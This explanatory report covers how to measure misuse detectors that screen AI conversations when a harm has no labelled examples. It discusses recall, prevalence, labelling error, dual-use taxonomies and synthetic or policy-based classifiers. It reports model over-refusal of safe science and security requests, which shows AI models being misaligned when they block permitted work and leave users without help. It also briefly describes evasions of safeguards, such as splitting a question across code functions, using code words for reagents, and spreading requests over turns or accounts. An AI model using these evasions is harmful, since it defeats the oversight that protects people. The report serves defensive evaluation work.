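# Evaluating misuse detectors on harm categories without labelled examples

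## Why is a detector hard to test when its most serious harm has no labelled examples?

A misuse detector is a classifier that labels requests to an AI model, the model's answers, or whole exchanges as harmful or not. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run misuse detectors alongside their models to catch people seeking help with weapons, cyberattacks or other harms. When a detector flags something, the system may block the answer, pass the request to a weaker model or refer the account for review.

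Testers normally evaluate a detector by running it on real cases that people have already labelled harmful or harmless and counting its mistakes. Researchers have tens of thousands of such examples for insults and hate speech, but for help with a biological or nuclear weapon they may have none, or a handful that came to light by accident. An unlabelled category is a kind of harm that has no representative set of labelled real examples.

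Many of these requests are also dual-use, meaning the answer could serve legitimate work or serious harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A pharmacologist and a poisoner might ask about those components in the same words.

### Where detectors sit

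The simplest arrangement puts one detector on the request and another on the answer. Anthropic used it in an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are detectors trained on synthetic examples written to fit a set of rules called a "constitution". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers evaded both detectors. Some split a harmful question across functions in a computer program and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model write "food flavorings" wherever it meant a chemical reagent, so the answer looked harmless to the second detector, which had no access to the request.

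An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues tested one by red-teaming, an organised attempt to find a system's failures before real attackers do. The red-teamers found 2 serious ways around the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair of classifiers. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few for a reliable comparison.

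OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast topic classifier that scans every conversation and passes biological, chemical and cybersecurity content to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block it. Other classifiers read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Accounts that reach a set level of risk get a deeper review.

A detector's position limits which harms it can catch. The detector in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, judges each turn of a conversation without memory of the others, so a user could still get past it by spreading harmful content thinly over many turns. Position also affects what a tester should count. Twenty harmless-looking messages can add up to one harmful project, so the percentage of messages caught is not the same measure as the percentage of projects caught.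 The examples below count single requests.

### The measures and how they fit together

Suppose a model receives a million requests and its detector flags 500 of them. Reviewers read all 500 and find that 8 are harmful. Nobody reads the other 999,500. The table shows two situations that fit these facts equally well.

| | If the detector missed 2 | If the detector missed 792 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 8 | 8 |
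| Harmless, flagged | 492 | 492 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 2 | 792 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 999,498 | 998,708 |
| Flag rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Precision | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate | 0.0492% | 0.0492% |
| Prevalence | 0.001% | 0.08% |
| Recall | 80% | 1% |

The flag rate is the share of all requests that the detector flags, and prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the detector flags. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags. Of these measures, recall matters most for a catastrophic harm and differs most between the columns. The 500 flagged requests are the same in both columns, so an auditor can't tell which column is true by studying them.

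Every flagged request is either harmful or harmless, and from this follows an identity that links the measures:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving it for recall gives:

recall = [flag rate − (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate] ÷ prevalence

A developer can read the flag rate from its logs and estimate the false positive rate from traffic it believes to be harmless. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, prevalence and recall. Reviewing the flagged requests gives only the product of the two, here 8 per million. That product is consistent with 10 harmful requests per million and a recall of 80%, but also with 800 per million and a recall of 1%.

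Even a developer who knew the prevalence would need a very precise estimate of the false positive rate to calculate recall. In the left-hand column, the prevalence is 10 per million and the false positive rate is 492 per million. If a tester estimated the false positive rate at 500 per million, an error of under 2%, the formula would give a recall close to zero instead of 80%. When harm is this rare, a small error in the false positive rate can be as large as the entire rate of correct flags, which here is 8 per million.

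The flag rate in the example is realistic, but the 8 harmful requests are invented. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.05% when they ran their final system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A flag rate measures the burden on users, and it can change independently of how well a detector catches attacks. In the same work, the exchange classifier flagged 0.038% of production traffic and the older pair of classifiers flagged 0.073%, yet the exchange classifier was harder to get around.

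Developers can also choose the flag rate. Most detectors score each input and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold never lowers recall or the false positive rate, so a developer chooses how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer misses. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold so that the detector would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This lets developers compare detectors that refuse ordinary conversations equally often, but the 0.1% figure isn't based on an estimate of how much harm gets through.

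### Why figures from one population fail in another

A false positive rate is an average over a set of harmless requests, so it can hide much higher rates on particular kinds of request. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two detectors to the same 0.1% false positive rate on WildChat and found that one still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other. Anthropic reported that the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model fired in under 5% of sessions, but *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) records refusals of ordinary board-exam questions in anatomy and physiology. The study was done from outside Anthropic and could not establish whether the documented biology classifier had caused these refusals. That now seems more likely, because Anthropic wrote in a post the following month that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology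 queries blocked.

Precision depends directly on prevalence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 99 sick people and 9,999 healthy ones in every million.

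Public benchmarks are far from these conditions. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 detectors on a set in which 54.7% of the samples were unsafe. The detector with the highest recall, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, caught 84% of the unsafe samples and, by their counts, wrongly flagged 46% of the safe ones, so about seven in ten of its flags were correct. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same two rates would make about one flag in 5,500 correct. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because all the safe samples came from a collection built to study toxic language. Even so, a detector's precision on this benchmark doesn't predict its precision in use.

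The evidence suggests that a detector's recall on well-labelled harms is a poor guide to its recall on unlabelled ones. Averaged over the 14 detectors, recall ranged from 78% for suicide and self-harm down to 43% for threats, and Harsh and colleagues had filtered terrorism and weapons out of their data. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a wider spread within a single detector. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 caught 76% of the paper's unsafe cybersecurity examples but under 4% of the examples built from the EU's AI Act.

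### Three ways to have no labels

"No labelled examples" can describe three situations, and they are easy to confuse because the spreadsheet looks equally bare in each.

Sometimes experts have defined the harm but nobody has real cases of it. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and Anthropic built a detector from the list. Once a harm is defined, a developer can immediately start substituting for real cases by writing synthetic examples, asking red-teamers to attempt the harm, or having reviewers look for it in live traffic. The developer can also use a policy-conditioned classifier, a detector that reads a written definition of the harm when it runs. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing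 in LLMs* (2026) prints such a definition for biological weapons. It is a few lines long and requires a yes-or-no answer for the whole conversation. The answer is "yes" if, for instance, academic framing "still enables real-world biological harm".

A developer may instead hold a few real examples that an earlier detector flagged or an investigator happened to pursue, which are not a random sample of the harm. The developer can still use all the substitutes above, as well as positive-unlabelled learning (PU learning), which trains a classifier from labelled cases of one class and a mixed unlabelled set. Standard PU learning assumes that the labelled cases were "selected completely at random" from their class (SCAR), and cases that an earlier detector flagged break this assumption. The table shows how badly such cases can mislead a test. Suppose the 8 harmful requests become the test set for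 a new detector, and the new detector flags those 8 and no other harmful request. Its recall is 100% on the test set but 80% or 1% on the traffic, depending on the column.

A harm may also lack labelled examples because nobody has yet named it. Evaluators then have no definition to work from and no examples to imitate, and recall has no fixed meaning because no one can say which requests to count. They can still use open-set detection, which tries to recognise inputs that belong to none of the classes seen in training, usually with a novelty score that measures how far an input lies from the training data. Red-teamers can also work from an open brief, and reviewers can read a random sample of traffic for anything alarming. Researchers simulate the situation with a held-out-category test, removing one known harm category from training and using it only for evaluation. The simulation is imperfect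 because someone had to name the category to remove it.

One subject can fall under more than one of these descriptions. The term "biological weapons" has a definition, but a new route to such a weapon may have neither a definition nor a name. Test sets also mix these situations. OpenAI built its test of the GPT-6 Astra misuse monitor from borderline or plausibly high-risk production cases, conversations its investigators had found, and synthetic examples of behaviours "not observed in production". Recall on such a set depends on the mix of cases, which the developer chooses.

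### Why the labels are missing

The simplest reason is that the harm is rare. If 10 requests per million are harmful, a reviewer reading traffic at random would have to read 100,000 requests, on average, to find one. Even much more common harms are hard to measure. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 per million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that small differences in method could change such estimates significantly. Reviewers can use sampling theory to calculate how much unflagged traffic they must read to put an upper limit on how many harmful requests the detector misses.

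Secrecy keeps testers from using some examples that exist or that experts could write. OpenAI developed three detailed scenarios for biological and chemical attacks, each with its own pathogen and type of attacker, and uses them to test its safeguards. It shares them only with selected outside parties because it considers the details hazardous. In the nuclear case, the NNSA had to keep information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so neither could give the other a set of real conversations. They used hundreds of synthetic prompts instead. The detector caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. On live traffic, it then flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, a kind of request that the synthetic prompts had not prepared it for.

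Privacy rules also skew which conversations get labelled. Anthropic states that by default its staff cannot read the conversations it retains, and that human review can happen only through a controlled path, for example after an automated system has flagged the content. This protects users, but it also means that labels accumulate for flagged conversations and hardly at all for missed ones, which a tester needs to measure recall. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. If only patients who test positive get the definitive examination, nobody learns how many sick people the test missed.

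Newer arrangements for business customers withhold even the flagged cases from the developer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which OpenAI receives a signal about the type of risk, but its staff see the content only if the customer decides to share it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, in which flags go to the customer's own reviewers, and acknowledges that a human reader adds value "by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". If the customer doesn't share its reviewers' findings, the developer can't measure the detector's precision on that traffic either.

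The shortage of qualified labellers also makes testing hard. Telling a vaccine project from a weapons project takes a specialist, and specialists disagree. In OpenAI's mental-health work, which drew on more than 170 clinicians, experts agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a model's response was desirable. In biology, both harmful and harmless cases can be hard to classify. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* reports three false alarms, including one on a protein from tick saliva that researchers use in work on anticoagulants, and attributes them to the same dual-use ambiguity that caused its detector's misses.

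A detector's measured recall and precision depend on where labellers draw the line between safe and unsafe. Harsh and colleagues labelled part of their data by a toxicity score. When they raised the score at which a sample counted as unsafe from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard's recall rose from 71% to 92% and its precision fell from 97% to 34%, although the detector had not changed. For dual-use requests, experts have to draw the line by judging what would help an attacker, which is harder to pin down than a toxicity score.

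Finally, some harms are too new to have left a record. Until a model can help design a novel pathogen, developers have no cases of successful misuse to learn from, so they will have none when the first capable model arrives. OpenAI distinguishes novices pursuing known pathogens from experts pursuing novel ones, and it is preparing for models that could help the experts. In September 2026, it was still developing the four scenarios meant to describe that threat.

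## When does a dual-use request count as misuse?

To measure recall, a tester first needs someone to decide which requests were harmful. For dual-use requests, that decision depends on which question the labeller answers.

Suppose a user gives a model the source code of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and asks for an input that demonstrates a known flaw. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 430 cybersecurity tasks, uses such a flaw as an example. A minimal demonstration only crashes PHP, but a published exploit for the same flaw gives an attacker remote control of a server.

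| What the label records | The labeller's question | Verdict on the PHP request |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Does it concern attacks on software? | Harmful |
| Intent | Does this person want to cause harm? | Unclear, since a maintainer would ask for the same thing |
| Practical help | How much closer would a correct answer bring an attacker to a working attack? | Harmless, since a crash gives an attacker little |
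| Severity | How bad would a successful attack be? | Harmful, since the attacker could take over a server |

Topic is the easiest of these to label, but a detector that relies on it will flag defenders along with attackers. Similarly, five of the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

The benchmark's own labels use a four-level scale to rate how much practical help a correct answer gives an attacker. At level 1, the answer shows only that the flaw exists and is reachable. At level 2 it gives the attacker a limited effect, at level 3 a reusable means of attack, and at level 4 the unauthorised result itself. Saebo and colleagues draw the line between levels 2 and 3, but another developer can move that line without relabelling anything, which a yes-or-no label wouldn't allow.

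They also tested the scale by asking two AI models to build exploits with and without a working demonstration. On level 4 tasks, a DeepSeek model succeeded 26 times out of 27 with the demonstration and 15 times without it. On level 3 tasks the difference was smaller, with 17 successes out of 24 with the demonstration and 14 without it. A comparable test in biology needs people to do laboratory work, and Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, call such studies expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Labels for biological requests therefore rest mostly on expert judgement.

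### OpenAI's three tiers for biology

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a taxonomy of biological content with three main tiers:

- **Biological weaponisation** is assistance with real-world weapons work that is "unlikely to have any legitimate use", such as evading the screening of DNA orders or optimising an attack.
- **High-risk dual use** is any help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, propagation, stabilisation or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent. Work on vaccines can fall here.
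- **Low-risk dual use** covers general explanations that wouldn't directly equip someone to run experiments, do computational research or acquire materials for high-risk work.

The weaponisation tier depends on the purpose of a request, which the labeller infers from the task. The two dual-use tiers differ in whether they involve practical help. The high-risk tier's wording covers viruses and bacteria but apparently not toxins, which don't replicate. However, OpenAI presents these tiers only as the most important parts of its taxonomy.

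Whether an answer breaks the rules depends on the user's access as well as the request's tier. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponisation requests and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. It was also building a programme to give vetted customers detailed dual-use answers, with weaponisation still blocked. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a stricter boundary for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The same answer can therefore be a violation for one user and permitted for another, so a test set should record the tier and the user's access separately. Test results also depend on which tiers are combined. When OpenAI tested its 2025 monitor, it counted both weaponisation and high-risk dual use as positives, so the recall doesn't show how well the monitor catches weaponisation alone.

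Marshall and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, divide requests differently from OpenAI. They say models should refuse to give any general user the material in their top tier, "catastrophe avoidance". They reserve a set of dual-use research for verified researchers and say models should always answer other questions on related biology. Both schemes put evasion of DNA screening in the top tier. Marshall and colleagues also put protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens there. OpenAI's wording would seem to place those protocols in its high-risk dual-use tier, because vaccine laboratories need such pathogens. Recall on the top tier therefore isn't comparable between the two schemes.

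Fifteen experts wrote the 542 BioTIER prompts and kept only those that reached consensus over three rounds of review. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the disputed requests, so a detector's score on the set can't measure how the detector handles them.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) describes a change in what OpenAI asks labellers and models to judge. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same electrical details, which are needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the request phrased as an engineering calculation but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". The paper labels the refused request malicious, though neither request states a harmful aim. Yuan and colleagues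 acknowledge that intent labels can be subjective and that their intent classifier sometimes marks dual-use prompts as malicious.

OpenAI previously told its models to refuse requests that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Its new policy depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". A model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not targeted and actionable help. The one exception is when a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building. The model should then refuse even information that the policy otherwise allows.

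Under this policy, a positive example consists of a request and an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that classifies each generated response under the biological taxonomy and determines whether the user can see it. A tester can't evaluate such a monitor with labelled requests alone. A detector that reads only the request has to predict what the answer will contain.

The change also makes the prevalence of positives depend on the model. On the same 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers judged 15% of o3's answers unsafe and 10% of GPT-5's. When a model refuses someone who is plainly seeking a weapon, the exchange contains no harmful answer, but the developer still wants to know about the account. OpenAI bans users for requesting such content, so it needs labels for requests as well as answers.

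Labellers also can't treat a lack of detail as proof that an answer is safe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sorted models' answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help each one gave. High-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe, because they could still reveal mechanisms or weak points. Concrete answers to a safer version of the task were unsafe much less often. An AI model graded the answers for harm, so the finding depends on the accuracy of those grades.

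### One request or a whole project

OpenAI concluded from its threat modelling that a biological attack would require an attacker to keep probing the model for weeks or months, and it lists the use of several accounts among the ways to evade its safeguards. In its September 2026 tests on self-harm and violence, OpenAI found that typically no single message reveals the harmful intent, though the wider conversation can. It now uses a safeguard called "safety context" that combines signals across conversations.

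If every step of a harmful project is permissible by itself, labellers who judge single requests will find no positives. Recall per request is then undefined, and recall per project is zero unless something else exposes the project.

The two measures can also differ when some steps are harmful. Suppose a detector has a 10% chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the others. It will flag at least one request in 88% of projects with 20 harmful requests. But an attacker who finds a wording that works will probably reuse it, so the requests are no longer independent and the project figure falls back towards 10%. Recall can also be higher per request than per project. Suppose a careless user sends 91 harmful requests and the detector flags them all, while nine careful users send one each and the detector misses them. Recall is then 91% per request and 10% per project.

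False alarms accumulate in the same way. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per request, a biologist who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag, again assuming independence. A developer that wants to catch projects therefore has to decide how many flags justify action. It also has to set a deadline, because a flag is too late once the attacker has all the necessary answers.

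To label a project, someone must first identify which conversations belong to it. This is hard when the conversations are spread across accounts, and harder when they are spread across companies. Marshall and colleagues warn that attackers could divide their questions among several developers' models, so that no single developer would have all the conversations.

### Pairs that keep the topic and change the purpose

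Developers can test whether a detector has learned more than a request's topic by giving it matched harmful and harmless requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a detector trained on such pairs. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless counterparts that keep the subject and much of the vocabulary but change the purpose. A prompt about committing arson and its counterpart about investigating a fire might both mention accelerants and ignition points. The developers keep both halves of a pair in the same data split. Otherwise the detector could be trained on one half and tested on the other, and its score would partly reflect exposure to the topic during training.

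A tester can choose to give credit only when the detector flags the harmful request and allows its harmless twin. Under this rule, a detector that flags every mention of arson has perfect recall but a pair score of zero. Uppaal and colleagues apply a similar rule to models' answers, using 115 sets that each contain a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task. A model passes a set only if all three answers are safe. Some models with nearly equal average safety differed clearly on this measure.

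However, the HaloGuard pairs differ in more than purpose. The developers require that the harmless version contain no operational detail, so a detector could tell the two versions apart by how much practical instruction the user wants. The pairs also omit the hardest dual-use case, a legitimate scientist who needs the operational detail. Uppaal and colleagues try to hold specificity constant, which makes their sets a better test of intent. Even then, a detector can judge purpose only from the text, and a poisoner can copy a pharmacologist's wording.

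### How often experts agree

Three security experts scored every demonstration request in CyberDualEval. Any two experts chose the same level 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a request was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, the 17.6% disagreement rate would mean that each expert was wrong about one time in ten. These requests are close to the line between safe and risky by design, so the error rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower.

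Biologists disagree about dual-use risk even when they can study a whole project. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) recruited 18 experienced reviewers and gave them files of four to eight pages on up to four real student projects. On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale. Two experts who had read the same file agreed on about 60% of the proposed safety measures. The researchers found no evidence that the experts' ratings varied less than those of 49 students.

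Greene and colleagues chose borderline projects and had reviewers work alone, without being able to question the project team, so normal committee reviews probably vary less. But using a committee doesn't eliminate the variation. Two of the eight experts who advised on one project wanted to stop it, and the researchers calculated that a random panel of five would have a 24% chance of including nobody with that view.

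Labellers seem to agree more when they record what an answer contains than when they score intent. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *BioDisclose* (2026), annotators graded how much biomedical information 250 answers disclosed and reached a kappa of 0.93. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 0.49 to 0.61 for telling substantive help from cautious partial compliance, and 0.08 to 0.25 for a structured score of intent. The studies used different material, and the BioDisclose sample deliberately included clear refusals and complete procedures, which are easier to grade, but the pattern still supports OpenAI's decision to judge answers.

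### What a small labelling error does to recall

Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. Experts label all 100 correctly but wrongly mark 1% of the harmless requests as harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the experts'.

| | Requests | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, labelled harmful | 100 | 95 |
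| Harmless, labelled harmful by mistake | 9,999 | 10 |
| All requests labelled harmful | 10,099 | 105 |

The measured recall is 105 ÷ 10,099, or about 1%, for a detector whose true recall is 95%. The mistaken labels outnumber the real cases by a hundred to one, so the test mostly measures how often the detector flags harmless requests. In general:

measured recall = [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × labelling error × false positive rate] ÷ [prevalence + (1 − prevalence) × labelling error]

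Here "labelling error" is the share of harmless requests that experts mark as harmful. Even an error of one in 10,000 would halve the measured recall, to 48%. The experts could mislabel only five or six of the 999,900 harmless requests if measured recall is to stay at 90%.

Assuming that detectors and experts make independent errors is optimistic, because they may misjudge the same borderline requests. If all of the detector's roughly 1,000 false alarms fell on requests that the experts had also mislabelled, measured recall would rise to 11% and measured precision would be 100%, although true precision is under 9%. If the experts' only mistakes were instead to overlook the same five harmful requests as the detector, measured recall would be 100%.

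Label errors matter on public benchmarks too, where harmful examples are far more common. The HaloGuard developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their detector's output differed from a benchmark's label, and judged the label wrong in 731 of them. Among the apparent misses, they judged 77% of the labels wrong. One prompt labelled harmful was "Tell me a joke about men". Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The developers call the corrected figures conservative, but they judged the cases by their own policy and reviewed only disagreements, so their count of misses leaves out any harmful prompt that both the benchmark and the detector had marked safe.

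Having a second and third expert confirm every harmful label helps less if the experts tend to mislabel the same requests. If their errors were independent, all three would agree on only about one wrong label in a million requests. But if each expert's 1% error rate came entirely from 2% of the harmless requests, each of which the expert had a 50% chance of mislabelling, all three would still agree on about 2,500 wrong labels. Measured recall would then stay below 4% even if every real case survived the review.

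Testers can avoid most of this by building a test set in which harmful cases are common. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a 1% labelling error lowers measured recall only from 95% to 94%. But for an unlabelled category, nobody has 100 real harmful requests to put in the set.

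## Can a written definition or synthetic examples stand in for real cases?

A developer with no real cases can still build a detector from a written definition of what it wants to catch. It can use a language model to turn the definition into thousands of synthetic requests and answers, then train a classifier on them. Or it can use a policy-conditioned classifier, which takes the definition as input along with each request. Measuring the detector's recall is harder, because the test cases often come from the same definition as the detector.

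### Training a classifier on synthetic examples

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they built a pair of classifiers to detect help with chemical weapons:

1. They wrote a constitution with a harmful and a harmless part. The harmful part covers acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading controls on such chemicals. The harmless part lists topics such as common medicines, cooking and school chemistry.
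2. They had a "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, write requests for each category and then answer them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals.
3. They multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards.
4. They trained two language models on these examples and a pool of ordinary harmless text. One judges the request. The other scores the answer as the model produces it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.
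5. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms on two public datasets below fixed limits.

Adding synthetic examples from the harmless part of the constitution improved the detection of attacks by over 40%. That part also lists serious harms such as building a bomb, creating ransomware and planning a school shooting, because this detector was meant only for chemical weapons. A detector trained this way has learned to let other harms through, so a developer can't expect it to catch an unlabelled category.

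Sharma and colleagues also left out some machine-generated "benign" examples because they were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier. This probably left the classifiers with fewer examples of dual-use requests to train on. The finished classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

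The protected model refused over 95% of synthetic jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The test included 5,681 attempts that used attack techniques absent from the training data. But every attempt targeted the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test measured recall on new attack techniques for a familiar harm. Human red-teamers spent thousands of hours on an earlier version without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten of their target questions. However, Anthropic reports that one participant in a later public demo found a universal jailbreak.

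### Reading the definition at the moment of use

A conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes two inputs, a policy and the content to judge, and produces a verdict with its reasoning. Developers can change what the model flags by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends the approach for emerging harms and for developers who have too few samples to train a classifier.

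The approach still depends on labels, but they can come from other harm categories. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. Using such a model on an unlabelled category assumes that skill in applying one policy carries over to another.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that supplied several policies at once and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data when training gpt-oss-safeguard, so on a biological policy the model has to rely on its earlier training. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of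 thousands of good labels could still do better.

Reasoning about a long policy is slow, too. *LPG* (2026), which proposes a faster design, found existing reasoning detectors to be more than ten times slower. OpenAI saves time by running a small, fast classifier before a reasoning model, but this limits recall. If the small classifier forwards 90% of harmful requests and the reasoning model catches 90% of those, the system catches 81%. Rewriting the policy can't recover the requests the small classifier missed.

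Sharma and colleagues directly compared classifiers trained on synthetic examples with a model prompted to act as a classifier. The trained classifiers, built from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks than the larger, prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even when its prompt included 32 examples. They also added fewer refusals on production traffic. This is good evidence for synthetic training on a harm that the examples cover, but the comparison didn't include any other harm.

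### Applying an unfamiliar policy

Many guard models, which are detectors sold or released as separate models, already include a policy in their prompt. In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested whether five of them could apply a new policy as well as a familiar one. The familiar policy came from MLCommons, an industry group whose list of hazards many developers use in training. The new one covered risks in financial services, such as misconduct and the disclosure of confidential information. They also tested the general chat model that each guard model was built on. The table shows the three largest pairs of guard and chat models.

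| Model | Recall, familiar policy | Recall, financial policy | Precision, financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its chat counterpart | 90% | 83% | 79% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 81% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B, its chat counterpart | 90% | 79% | 82% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 90% | 74% | 96% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, its chat counterpart | 82% | 80% | 95% |

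On the financial policy, the chat models caught more violations than the guard models at about the same precision. Training on one policy seems to have made the guard models worse at following another. Harder requests alone can't explain the gap, because the chat models lost less recall on the financial requests. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that classifiers built from models with safety training did worse than classifiers built from a model without it, probably because the earlier training had taught a different idea of harm.

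Liu and colleagues' remedy, Augmented Policy Training, changes the policy during training but not the requests. For some examples, they delete one to five harm categories from the policy at random. For others, a language model rewrites the policy to forbid a request it previously allowed, and the label changes from safe to unsafe. A classifier that has memorised the original policy will get the rewritten examples wrong, so it has to learn to use the policy text in its prompt.

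A small Llama model caught 55% of the financial violations at 99% precision with ordinary training, and 78% at 90% precision with Augmented Policy Training. Both changes were necessary, since training on the rewritten policies alone produced a model that flagged everything. The benefit was less clear for a small Gemma model. Its recall rose from 72% to 81% compared with the original chat model, but its precision fell from 93% to 80%.

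A developer can also train a model on many policies. *GSPR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on varying selections from 167 policies, drawn from 19 classification schemes, and rewarded them for reaching the right verdict and naming the right category. On four datasets with policies absent from training, the version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B averaged 93.1% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for the unmodified model. An older Qwen model improved by about six percentage points.

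These results are weak evidence about how detectors handle new harms. The four datasets cover hate, violence, self-harm and similar subjects, which are standard in safety training data, so most of the harms were familiar even though the policies were new. Accuracy is also a poor measure here. In one dataset, 854 of 939 answers were safe, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 91%, and the Qwen3 version scored 92%. Another dataset contained only harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

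*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on progressively less familiar policies, which averaged about 20 rules each. Models got credit only for identifying exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts.

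Exact matching makes the underlying judgements look worse than they are. If a policy has 20 rules and errors are independent, a score of 54% requires about 97% accuracy on each rule, and a score of 13% requires about 90%. Still, the error rate per rule roughly triples, from about 3% to about 10%. The drop caused by exceptions matters for dual-use requests because biological policies often make exceptions for defensive work or vetted users.

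### Held-out-category tests

To test a policy-conditioned classifier on a held-out category, researchers might remove the definition and examples of chemical weapons from the training data, then supply only the definition during the test. They can use the recall they measure to estimate the classifier's recall on a harm that the developer can define but has no examples of.

The recall estimate will be too high if the remaining categories overlap with the held-out one. A request for a nerve agent might remain in the training data under "terrorism", or the classifier might learn similar wording from requests about explosives. Suppose 60 of 100 held-out requests resemble something in training, and the detector catches 90% of those but only 30% of the other 40. Its measured recall is 66%, but 30% would be a better guess for a harm that doesn't resemble anything in training.

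Liu and colleagues found differences at least this large on Do-Not-Answer, a dataset where only some harms overlap with the MLCommons list. Across seven models, the average miss rate was under 4% for illegal activity, which overlaps heavily, but 75% for misleading information. Overlap also raised scores in *UniGuard* (2026). Training a small detector on policies from the same benchmark as the test raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 but brought only minor gains on two other benchmarks.

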